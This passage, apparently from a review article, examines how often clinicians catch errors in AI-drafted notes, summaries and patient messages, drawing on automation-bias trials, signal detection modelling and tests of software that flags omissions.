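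Four errors are too few to establish whether catch rates rise or fall with difficulty. There are 24 ways to order four errors, so even a steady fall in catch rate from the easiest to the hardest would have a 1 in 24 chance (4%) of arising by luck. A test that also allowed for the opposite trend would double this to 8%, above the usual 5% cut-off. Adding physicians would make each rate more precise but would not add errors. The four errors also differ in more than difficulty, since some physicians may have left the typo in on purpose. All four came with short messages, so they provide no evidence about long records.

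Comparisons between reviewers give somewhat better evidence about the effect of knowledge. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions reduced accuracy much more among inexperienced readers than among very experienced ones, though even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. Knowledge therefore probably protects reviewers to some extent, but this evidence comes from diagnosis and compares people with different experience, not errors of different difficulty.

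The effect of a long record depends on how often it repeats the fact in question. If a reviewer has time to read a share s of the record, and the fact appears in k places scattered at random, then:

chance of seeing the fact = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

A reviewer who reads a tenth of the record has a 10% chance of seeing a fact that appears once and a 41% chance of seeing one that appears five times. A dose repeated daily in the notes of a three-week stay may therefore be easier to check than a dose recorded once in a three-day stay. A search function would help with both, but only if the reviewer already suspects the dose.

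No study appears to have measured how the share of errors clinicians catch changes with the length of the record. In November 2026, a team at Stony Brook University Hospital in New York published a comparison of AI-generated and human-written discharge summaries for 60 internal medicine stays of 7 to 21 days. Hospital doctors and primary care physicians read both summaries of each stay and preferred the AI version in 95% of cases, according to Head Topics' *AI Discharge Summaries Improve Accuracy And Clinician Satisfaction At Stony Brook*. They also rated the AI summaries higher for accuracy and completeness, as UA.News' *In 95% of cases, doctors chose AI-generated discharge summaries* reports. Both kinds of summary contained errors, and the reviewers' estimates of how severe or likely the resulting harm would be did not differ significantly between the two.

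A doctor can rightly prefer the clearer and more complete of two summaries and still overlook a wrong dose in it, so preference doesn't measure error detection. The accuracy scores, like the physicians' ratings at UC Davis, reflect only the errors reviewers noticed. The strong preference may also reflect how hard it is for human authors to summarize long stays.

All 60 stays were long, so the study can't show whether length made any difference. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) covers stays of three to six days in San Francisco, but the two studies also differ in hospital and reviewers, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of length. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* found that clinicians' overall confidence in AI-written summaries at Imperial College Healthcare in London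 did not vary significantly with length of stay. However, that study set aside only nine stays for testing, too few to detect anything but a very large effect, and confidence is again a rating.

According to earlier research cited in the review about medical education, people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. It is reasonable to expect this with long records as well as medically difficult cases, but there is almost no direct evidence on record length.

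### Drafts that read well

Reviewers may assume that a fluent draft is medically sound because it is easy to read and sounds as if a competent clinician wrote it. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) quotes Sarah Preum, whose team ran the Dartmouth analysis of portal conversations, as saying that AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one."

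The worry about fluent output rests mostly on opinion. The review *Large language models in emergency medicine education* traces warnings about it to viewpoint and survey papers. In the interview study *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, some trainee general practitioners in Germany said that fluent, plausible answers are persuasive, and three recalled a case in which they had been at risk of being strongly influenced. Such accounts miss anyone who was persuaded by fluent text without noticing.

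To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would need to keep the error the same and change only the wording. For example, one group might read a wrong dose in a polished paragraph while another reads the same dose in clumsy, abbreviated prose. *Augmentation or erosion*, which searched four databases in July and August 2026, describes the effect of fluent language as a hypothesis that the studies it identified had not tested directly. Its author selected the studies alone and excluded preprints, so he could have missed a relevant experiment.

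The closest available experiment varied the format of AI advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone, while three other groups each got GPT-4's advice in a different format, including any mistakes. The study counted radiologists as following a wrong diagnosis if their own answer matched it.

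| Form of advice | Average length | Wrong diagnoses in 20 cases | Share of wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 63 words | 5 | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 209 words | 7 | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 4 | 30.4% |

For the list of five, the table counts only the first diagnosis. The lower figure in each range is for wrong diagnoses whose explanation was correct, and the higher figure is for those whose explanation was also wrong.

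Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses far more often when they saw a list than when they saw step-by-step reasoning. Both formats were long, so greater length and detail alone would not explain the difference. The group with step-by-step reasoning was also the most accurate overall, 12.2 percentage points above the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify errors.

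The trial doesn't settle this, because the model made different mistakes in different formats. The seven mistakes in the list format may have included some that radiologists would have made unaided. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were either right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. They note that this also removed the cases in which the advice made the most difference. GPT-4 also wrote fluently in all three formats, so the trial tested how advice is organized more than how fluent it is.

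Other research on explanations is less encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

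Citations can have a similar effect. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians judged whether the sources shown with the model's answer supported it. Some physicians answered correctly at first and then saw a wrong answer from the model. They gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the model's answer, and in 2 of 25 when they thought none did.

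This large difference suggests that apparent evidence can make a wrong answer much more persuasive. But the study did not randomly assign supportive sources, so some physicians may have seen support in them because they already found the wrong answer convincing.

*Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI* (Kaur, Budko and colleagues, 2025) tested whether clinicians can recognize AI-written replies. It provides little evidence about errors, although it sounds relevant to fluency. The study showed 49 primary care clinicians 20 replies to patients, ten by GPT-3.5 and ten by real doctors. The clinicians correctly identified 73% of the GPT replies, but they also attributed half of the genuine replies to GPT, so the 73% overstates how well they could tell the two apart. Across all the replies they were right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

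In Kaur and colleagues' study, clinicians rated GPT's replies as more readable (4.50 out of 5, compared with 4.13), but ratings for medical accuracy did not differ significantly. Clinicians who were better at identifying GPT's replies did not rate quality significantly differently from the others, which is a slight hint that recognizing machine-written text doesn't make clinicians judge it more harshly. But Kaur and colleagues planted no errors and did not ask the clinicians to find any, and clinicians could catch or miss a wrong dose whether or not they recognized that a machine wrote the reply.

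The Becker's Hospital Review article *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* links Small and colleagues' results on hospital summaries to a tendency to trust polished AI output. But the AI-written and physician-written summaries differed in their errors as well as their polish. Fluency could well affect detection, but nobody has yet shown how much.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

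Biro and colleagues suggested a *vigilance decrement* as one reason for the misses in their simulation. This is a decline over time in how well people watch for something that seldom happens.

When errors are rare, reviewers may also catch a smaller share of them, even if their attention doesn't lapse. A reviewer who expects few errors needs stronger signs of one before stopping to check, and this can be true from the first draft of the day.

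Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability from their readiness to flag a draft. In its simplest form, the theory represents how suspicious each draft seems to the reviewer as a number. For correct drafts, these numbers follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For faulty drafts, the curve has the same shape but a higher average, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling faulty drafts from correct ones. The reviewer flags every draft whose number is above a threshold.

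A low threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. The best compromise depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose an impression is L times as likely to come from a faulty draft as from a correct one, and p is the share of drafts that are faulty. The odds that this draft is faulty are L × p/(1 − p). Flagging it is worthwhile when those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. The reviewer should therefore flag a draft when L is greater than:

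β = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

This puts the threshold at c = ln β/d′ + d′/2 on the scale of impressions. The catch rate is the share of the faulty drafts' curve above c, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the correct drafts' curve above c.

The table below is an illustration, not a measurement of clinicians. It assumes a d′ of 1.5 and that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. One column uses the error rate in Biro and colleagues' simulation, and the other assumes that one draft in 50 is faulty. Both columns cover 900 drafts, each with at most one error.

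| | 4 in 18 drafts faulty | 1 in 50 drafts faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 200 | 18 |
| Best β | 0.35 | 4.9 |
| Catch rate | 93% | 38% |
| False-alarm rate | 48% | 3.5% |
| Correct drafts flagged | 336 | 31 |
| Surviving errors | 15 | 11 |

The reviewer is equally able in both columns, but the catch rate falls from 93% to 38% with the better model. That model produces 91% fewer faulty drafts, but the reviewer misses only about a quarter fewer errors. If the reviewer kept the threshold used with the weaker model, they would miss only about one error but flag 423 correct drafts instead of 31. Under the assumed costs, those extra checks would not be worth it.

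The best catch rate depends heavily on how much worse a miss is assumed to be than a false alarm. If a miss were 100 times as bad, the best catch rate with one faulty draft in 50 would be 89%. That ratio may fit a missed emergency better than a misspelled drug name. The clinician and the patient may also disagree about the ratio, because the clinician loses time to every false alarm while the patient suffers most of the harm from a miss. A busy clinician could therefore settle on a threshold that helps clear the inbox but is much too high for the patient's safety.

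A d′ of 1.5 is plausible for some kinds of checking. The rough catch and false-alarm rates estimated earlier for the two doctors in Ben Abacha and colleagues' study give d′ values of about 1.65 and 1.14. By the same calculation, the clinicians who tried to recognize GPT's replies had a d′ of about 0.6. But a reviewer's d′ can vary with the type of error, since a doctor may be excellent at spotting a wrong dose and unable to tell whether a vaccine schedule is up to date.

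In the actual simulation, physicians caught about a third of the errors, not the 93% in the illustration. In this model, low ability alone can't explain the gap. A reviewer who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, and can't tell faulty drafts from sound ones, should flag every draft when 4 in 18 are faulty. With the same weighting and a d′ of 1.5, a reviewer should catch only a third of the errors if they expect about one draft in 60 to be faulty. The physicians may have expected errors to be about that rare. They may also have cared less about misses because the patients were fictitious, or not realized that a particular draft needed checking.

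Recording false alarms throughout a session would help distinguish these explanations. If catches and false alarms fall together, reviewers have probably raised their threshold for flagging an error. If catches fall while false alarms hold steady or rise, reviewers have become worse at telling good drafts from bad, as they might when they tire. A simulation with 18 drafts and four errors is too short to show either pattern. The theory gives good reason to expect lower catch rates when errors are rare, but no study described here varied the error rate among clinicians reviewing drafts.

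### Trials of deliberately wrong advice

Experiments on diagnosis provide the strongest evidence that wrong output from a language model can mislead physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, reports the trial of 44 physicians that NEJM Clinician summarized. The physicians, all registered in Pakistan, had 75 minutes for six cases, and half of them got ChatGPT-4o recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

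Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the answers for diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed set.

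These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed set were sound. If both groups did equally well on the cases with sound recommendations, the entire 14.4-point difference in first-choice diagnostic accuracy came from the three cases with wrong ones. Physicians given the flawed set would then have been about 62% accurate on those three, compared with 90.5% for physicians who got correct advice. The true figure could be higher or lower, since a physician who notices one bad recommendation may start to distrust good ones.

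Even at 62%, the physicians would have got most of the faulty cases right, whereas those in the simulated inbox missed about two thirds of the errors. Differences between the tasks could account for much of this gap. Each case in the trial asked for a diagnosis, so the physician knew which question to think about. A drafted message or note contains many statements, and the reviewer doesn't know in advance which ones need thought. Physicians in the trial could also avoid an error by ignoring the wrong advice, but an error in a draft remains unless the reviewer corrects it. The trial therefore can't be used to estimate how often clinicians catch errors in drafts.

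Unlike this trial, a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals included a comparison with unaided work. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, incorrect recommendations reduced accuracy below what participants achieved without help, while correct recommendations made an accurate decision ten times as likely. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, because a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.

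Doctors also accepted wrong machine output in routine care before language models. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease consultations, describes a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control the heart rhythm or prevent clots. They rejected a larger share of errors than the physicians in the simulated inbox did. A clinician can check such a reading by looking at one tracing, which is much less work than searching a hospital chart.

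Half of the recommendations in Qazi and colleagues' flawed set were wrong, far more than a good tool would produce, so an alert physician had several chances to become suspicious. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomized trial with natural errors, in which the model's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings (2.3%). In 477 readings, about four for every wrong prediction, the diagnosis was wrong without the tool and right with it. With that record, trusting the tool is reasonable on average, and readers get little practice at overruling it.

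*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial of a "nudge" meant to correct physicians' expectations directly. Researchers randomized 72 AI-trained physicians, who each evaluated six cases. All of them received the model's recommendations, and one group also received the nudge, which told them how accurate the model generally is and gave a color-coded confidence signal for each case, according to the registry summary on Syfrah. In signal detection terms, the information about general accuracy informs the physician's estimate of p, and the confidence signal adjusts it case by case. The trial is again about diagnosis, and it compares physicians with and without the nudge, not common and rare errors.

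### Complexity and fluency together

No experiment appears to have varied case complexity and fluency in the same set of drafts. None of the nine main studies appraised in *Augmentation or erosion* did, nor did the trials above. The combination matters because fluent prose may have little influence when reviewers can check a fact at a glance, but may be all they have to go on when the fact is somewhere in three weeks of notes.

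Researchers could test this by putting the same error into polished and clumsy drafts, each with a short or a long source record. They would then compare how much polish lowers the catch rate for short and long records. In an invented example, polish might lower the rate from 60% to 55% with short records and from 40% to 15% with long ones, so the drop would be 20 points larger with long records.

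Such an experiment would need about 196 reviews of faulty drafts in each of the four conditions, or 784 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference. This assumes catch rates near 50% and independent reviews. At the simulation's error rate of 4 in 18, clinicians would have to review about 3,500 drafts to reach that total. If only one draft in 50 were faulty, they would have to review about 39,000, or nearly 2,000 each for a group of 20 physicians.

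## Tools and procedures meant to help the reviewer

A tool can be good at finding errors without helping clinicians catch more of them, because they may ignore its warnings or it may flag only errors they would have caught anyway. The papers on three recent systems for finding omissions include only one trial with clinicians, a small test of the CARE flags.

### Models also overlook missing facts

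Hospitals can use a second language model, called a judge, to compare each draft with the transcript and report problems. Fox and colleagues built their 500 pairs of notes to test whether such judges detect omissions. Each pair has a note checked against the facts in its transcript and a copy with one planted error. The error is a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202.

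The team ran eight judge designs on 495 of the pairs. The designs covered every combination of three choices:

- checking only that the transcript supports the note, or also that nothing important is missing
- answering yes or no, or giving a score from 0 to 10
- asking once, or combining eight answers

The team used the looser paired scoring described earlier, with ties counted as half, so guessing would score 0.50. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

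On single notes, which are all a hospital has, the best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes. That difference could easily be due to chance. Two of the yes/no designs flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also about 32% of complete notes.

Fox and colleagues think the judges fail because an omission leaves no text to compare with the transcript. Rewording the instructions, taking more votes and having software search for a better prompt did not produce a usable detector. The physicians working in the simulated inbox caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so the difficulty with omissions may be specific to software.

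### Listing the facts, then checking each one

The remedy is to replace the question "Is anything missing?" with many questions about particular facts. One version does this in separate steps:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. In one test, it listed about 39 per note.
2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the importance of the rest.
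3. A judge decides whether each fact is fully present in the note, partly present or absent, and a further check looks again for the absent ones.
4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

The last step matters because one missing fact barely changes an average. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. On a subset of the pairs, flagging notes with low averages found 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging any missing critical fact found 20.6% with the same number of false alarms.

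The other version puts the whole procedure into one prompt, which the automated search produced. It tells a model to list the transcript's facts, check the note for each one and give a score. The prompt worked only after the researchers let the model reason at greater length. They then flagged any note that scored below 10 out of 10 in at least two of three runs.

| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
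|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 72 of 293 (24.6%) | 108 of 293 (36.9%) |
| Complete notes flagged | 3 of 112 (2.7%) | 7 of 112 (6.2%) |
| Critical omissions flagged | 60 of 151 (39.7%) | 89 of 151 (58.9%) |
| Omissions flagged when the note restates the fact elsewhere | 0 of 57 | 4 of 57 |
| Reported cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the clinician gets | The missing fact and its importance | A score |

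Both versions are much better than the eight original designs, but the better one still misses more than 60% of the omissions. The team also chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results. This doesn't seem to have inflated the result for the separate steps, because the rule found 27.8% of omissions in the pairs not used to choose it.

The team also ran both versions on real drafts, which were harder. It used 261 notes from its census of three commercial scribes, 87 with a confirmed omission and 174 with no confirmed error. The separate steps flagged 51.7% of the notes with an omission and 22.4% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions, because the census counted errors strictly. After the team reset the single prompt's threshold for these notes, the prompt found 32.2% of the omissions, with a false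 alarm rate of 5.2%. A hospital would have to set the threshold using its own notes before relying on either version.

Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which gives them a commercial interest in showing that ordinary judges fail and that a redesigned one works. They also designed the version with separate steps. They released the 500 pairs, the prompts and the judges' answers on them, so others can check the main results. But no clinician reviewed drafts with either version, so the study doesn't show whether either one raises clinicians' catch rate.

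### How many flags would be right

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common omissions are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 notes (5%) have an omission. The single prompt would flag 18 of those 50 (36.9%) and 59 of the 950 complete notes (6.2%), so 18 of its 77 flags, or about one in four, would be correct. The separate steps would flag 12 notes with omissions and 26 complete ones, so about one in three flags would be correct.

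These figures are rough because the false-alarm rates come from only 112 complete notes. The 95% confidence interval for the single prompt's rate runs from 3.1% to 12.3%, so between 14% and 39% of its flags would be right. If half of all notes had an omission, about 86% of its flags would be right. Audits report such different omission rates that a hospital can't predict this share from published error rates.

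How long a false alarm takes to check depends on how specific the flag is. A low score means only that something may be missing, so the clinician has to compare the whole note with the transcript. If one flag in four is correct, the clinician does this four times, on average, for each omission found. A flag that names the missing item, such as a penicillin allergy, takes a few seconds to check. The more expensive version could therefore save money if the clinician time it saves costs more than the extra 40 cents per note.

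### A ranked list of possible omissions

A hospital chart is much longer than a visit transcript, so having a language model judge every sentence is slow and expensive. *OmitEHR* describes a tool trained on clinicians' summaries to identify which facts are worth including. For 5,000 hospital stays, its developers had a language model mark which sentences in each chart the clinician's summary reflected, then trained a smaller model to predict those marks.

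For a new stay, the smaller model ranks the chart's sentences by how likely a clinician would be to include them. A language model checks whether the draft covers the top 100, and the tool lists any that the draft leaves out. This takes 18 to 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary.

In the review described earlier, two clinicians judged 250 of the tool's candidates, the top ten for each of 25 AI-written summaries. At least one clinician accepted 141, and both accepted 71. They also judged 250 candidates from a system that used a language model to rate the importance of every sentence. At least one clinician accepted 83 of those, and both accepted 17. The clinicians did not know which system had produced each candidate.

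This is good evidence that OmitEHR's list is better than the alternative's, but the absolute numbers are less certain. Each candidate came with a short explanation written by a language model, which may have influenced the clinicians. The test also had no decoys, such as facts already in the summary, so it didn't measure how readily the clinicians would have accepted a wrong candidate.

The test also did not measure how many omissions the list left out. A chart had about 580 sentences on average, and 37% of the sentences in the test charts counted as worth including. That is about 215 per chart, so a cutoff of 100 is bound to exclude many. On average, the top 100 contained 52% of the sentences worth including.

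The clinicians judged candidate omissions that OmitEHR had already found and did not review any summaries without it. The results therefore show that the tool finds real omissions, but not whether it helps clinicians catch a larger share of them.

### Flags tested with clinicians

Bedi and colleagues developed CARE, which puts red flags on summary sentences that may be unsupported and blue flags on source sentences that may be important and missing from the summary. A language model scores each source sentence five times for importance and for whether the summary covers it, and the software flags the sentence if its average scores pass two thresholds.

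A hospital sets those thresholds using its own documents with known omissions. It chooses the maximum average share of omissions that may go unflagged, such as 15%, and the method finds thresholds that meet this limit with 95% confidence. The guarantee covers the average across similar documents, so a single summary could still have many unflagged omissions.

Strict targets leave clinicians with a lot to read. With a 15% target, CARE flagged about 90% of the omissions in hospital stays, but to do so it flagged 71 of the 115 sentences in an average record. For visits, it flagged 15 of 52. A clinician who has to read 62% of the record saves little of the time that the draft was supposed to save.

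In the study of three clinicians described earlier, each of the 75 reviews was randomly assigned to include or omit flags from an earlier version of CARE. The flags averaged 25 per review.

| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions highlighted or flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Unsupported sentences removed or rewritten | 47% | 56% |
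| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The 79.0% counts every omission that CARE flagged, even if the clinician did nothing about it. The flags raised this measure by 28.6 percentage points, while the clinicians' own highlights rose by 9.9 points (p = 0.08). Some clinicians may have seen no need to highlight a sentence that was already flagged. They may also have learned to skip the flags, because only 17.7% of the flagged sentences matched an omission on GPT-5's list.

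There is no evidence in the edited summaries that the flags improved them. GPT-5 rechecked 70 of the summaries and found that editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. The flags also don't explain the extra unsupported sentences that clinicians removed, because clinicians edited 51% of flagged unsupported sentences and 58% of unflagged ones.

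CARE showed clinicians more omissions without taking more of their time, but the study did not establish that they corrected more. Three reviewers are too few to rule out a benefit, especially as all three highlighted at least slightly more omissions when they had flags.

### Links from each sentence to its source

Some drafting tools, including newer versions of the hospital-course tool that NYU Langone tested, link each statement to its source notes. These links should help most with altered facts. A reviewer checking one of the 17-sentence summaries described earlier would read 17 linked passages instead of searching the record 17 times.

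Links are less reliable for catching other errors. An unsupported addition may have no link, which is a useful warning, or it may link to a passage on the same topic that doesn't support it. A draft that gives a patient's old blood thinner dose could correctly cite the note that recorded it, while the new dose is in a later note that the reviewer never opens. An omitted fact has no link because the draft has no sentence about it.

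Links might also make clinicians less careful, as may have happened in the dermatology study when wrong answers were shown with sources. A trial would have to give similar clinicians the same faulty drafts, with and without links, to find out whether links raise or lower the catch rate.

### Why a second reader needs to make different mistakes

The value of a checking tool depends on whether it finds the errors that clinicians miss. If clinicians catch a share c of the omissions and the tool a share t, then:

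combined catch rate = c + t − share that both catch

Suppose clinicians catch a third of omissions, roughly the figure from the simulated inbox, and the single prompt catches 36.9%. If their misses are independent, their catches overlap on 12.3% of omissions (0.333 × 0.369) and together they catch about 58%, so the prompt adds about 25 percentage points. If the prompt catches every omission that clinicians catch, together they catch only 36.9%, and the prompt adds fewer than four points.

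Both totals assume that clinicians act on every correct flag. If they acted on only a third of the useful flags, roughly the ratio of the two gains in the CARE study, the combined rate with independent misses would be about 42% instead of 58%.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, argue that before hospitals adopt a model, they should measure how much its errors overlap with those of clinicians. They write about diagnosis, but the reasoning applies to any second reader. In their proposed audit, clinicians first judge a set of cases alone. The model then judges the same cases, and evaluators count how often only the clinician was wrong, only the model was wrong, or both were.

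They give an invented example with 1,000 cases, in which clinicians are wrong in 95 and the model in 75. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases (0.095 × 0.075 × 1,000), and the model would be right in the other 88 that the clinicians got wrong. The audit shows 15 such shared errors, so the model is right in only 80. That is still a large benefit, but about twice as many errors get past both readers as the hospital would expect from the separate error rates.

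Some overlap is likely because some cases are hard for everyone and models learn from text that clinicians wrote. Amoei and colleagues cite a software experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. OmitEHR may be especially prone to this overlap because it learned what matters from clinicians' past summaries. If clinicians habitually leave out a useful fact, the tool will probably rank it low.

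Clinicians and models can also give more similar answers when one sees the other's work first. In a trial that Amoei and colleagues describe, a model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, but in 3% when it answered first. This supports hiding the draft from the model that lists the transcript's facts, as Fox and colleagues do.

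The CARE study allows a rough check of whether flags and clinicians miss the same omissions. Its flags marked 56.7% of the omissions, and clinicians without flags found 50.4%. If their misses were independent, the combined rate would be 1 − 0.433 × 0.496, or 79%, the same as the study measured. However, clinicians with flags found 60.3%, and using that figure raises the expected combined rate to 83%. Those clinicians could see the flags while they searched, so the study can't properly show what they would have found alone.

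A proper audit of whether a model and clinicians make the same errors requires many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest accepting a model only if it and the clinicians are wrong together no more than 1.2 times as often as independence would predict, with the whole confidence interval below that limit. At the error rates in their example, a model whose errors were independent of the clinicians' would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts judge 20,000 cases, and they would have to repeat the work after major updates to the model. A smaller audit could still reveal severe overlap, but it couldn't show that the errors are independent.

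Amoei and colleagues' advice that clinicians record their own judgment before seeing the model's is also hard to apply to drafting. A clinician can record a diagnosis in one line, but producing an independent version of a visit note means writing the whole note. As a compromise, before opening the draft, the clinician could jot down the few facts that the note must contain. The paper presents no new data, so it doesn't show whether either procedure would help.

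### Checklists, training and test errors

A forced checklist would stop clinicians from signing until they had confirmed items such as allergies, doses and follow-up. Like the fact-by-fact software, it replaces a general search with specific questions. Fox and colleagues found that giving an automated judge a list of facts raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.63, while software that had to give a verdict on each fact reached 0.79. If people behave similarly, a checklist displayed beside the draft would help less than one that requires an answer for each item.

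Similarly, in the exercise by Bedi and colleagues described earlier, clinicians who judged every sentence came much closer to GPT-5's list of omissions than clinicians who searched freely. But these clinicians were labeling data for research, and a busy doctor can tick "allergies checked" without looking. A form that asks which allergies the patient reported would be harder to complete without checking, though it would take longer.

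*Cognitive forcing* is a related approach that teaches people to stop and question their first impression, for example by asking what else could explain the symptoms. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2014 controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues in which it did not reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. Telling reviewers to stop and think may therefore not help either. The trial is weaker evidence about reviewing drafts, though, because experienced clinicians may respond differently and comparing a dose with the chart is a different task from making a diagnosis.

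Training in the use of AI doesn't seem to be enough. In the trial described earlier, ChatGPT's faulty diagnostic advice misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. All the participants had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. A course in which clinicians practice finding errors in drafts and see the ones they missed might work better than general teaching about AI.

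A hospital could also plant test errors in routine drafts. The software would record whether the clinician corrected each one and would keep any uncorrected errors from reaching a patient or the chart. This would measure how often clinicians catch errors during ordinary work.

Test errors might also make reviewers more alert by making errors less rare. In the earlier signal detection illustration, the best catch rate was 38% when 2% of drafts were faulty. If test errors raised that share to 6%, the same reviewer's best catch rate would be 67%, and the false-alarm rate would rise from 3.5% to about 15%. This assumes that reviewers can't tell test errors from the model's own errors and care equally about missing either. They might instead learn to spot test errors without getting better at finding the model's own.

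Measuring individual clinicians this way would be slow. A clinician who received one test error a week would see about 50 in a year. If they caught a third, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, too wide to distinguish most clinicians from their colleagues. Pooling a year's results from 20 clinicians would reduce the margin to about three points, or somewhat more because each clinician contributes many of the reviews. That is precise enough to show whether a new set of flags or a checklist changed the department's catch rate for the kinds of error it planted.

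## What clinicians' edits record and what models learn from them

Measuring a catch rate with test errors takes extra work, but drafting software already records what clinicians do with each draft. Health systems use these logs to report how many drafts clinicians use, how long they spend on messages and how much of the text they change, but none of these figures measures the share of errors they catch. The edits can also become training data for later models, so an error that a clinician overlooks could affect future drafts as well as the patient.

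### Why an edit log isn't a catch rate

When a clinician signs a draft unchanged, the draft may be correct, the clinician may not have read it, or the clinician may have read it and missed an error. The log entry is the same in all three cases. Heavy editing is just as hard to interpret, because a clinician can turn every paragraph into bullet points and leave a wrong dose in place.

The vendor in the 2024 scribe pilot at UC Davis measured editing with a formula that amounts to:

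share of words changed = (words added + substituted + deleted) / words in the final note

In a 500-word note, correcting a dose might change one word, or 0.2% of the text. Moving a correct 50-word paragraph to another section deletes 50 words and adds 50, or 20%.

Taylor and colleagues report that, by this measure, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply figures for only those 960 of the 7,545 notes. Physicians in the pilot gave a perfect score to 68% of the drafts they rated, so all 143 unedited notes could have been fine, but it is equally possible that nobody read some of them closely.

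On average, individual physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words. The ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4%, compared with 8.3% for family doctors, yet they gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated. Their heavy editing probably had more to do with their preferences than with errors, though there were only three of these specialists and the notes they rated may not be the ones they edited.

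Taylor and colleagues suggest watching for changes in the numbers of unedited and heavily edited notes as an early sign that physicians have become less vigilant. Even a perfect count of corrections could not show on its own whether vigilance had fallen, because the number of corrections per draft is e × c, the errors per draft multiplied by the catch rate, and either one can change. The numbers below are invented.

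| | At first | Better model | Less careful review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per draft (e) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Catch rate (c) | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Corrections per draft | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Surviving errors per document | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.05 |

Corrections fall by half in both of the later scenarios, but the number of errors that remain after clinicians' edits halves in one and rises by 75% in the other.

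### Use and time in three message pilots

Stanford tested AI-drafted replies with 162 clinicians for five weeks in the summer of 2023. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) counted a draft as used if the clinician clicked "start with draft", even if they then deleted every word. It did not count a draft as used if the clinician borrowed an idea from it but wrote the reply from scratch.

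The average clinician used 20% of the drafts available for their replies. Across all clinicians combined, the share was 14% (an average of 8.6 drafts used out of 59.4 available), which implies that clinicians who answered more messages tended to use a smaller share. A health system could honestly report either percentage.

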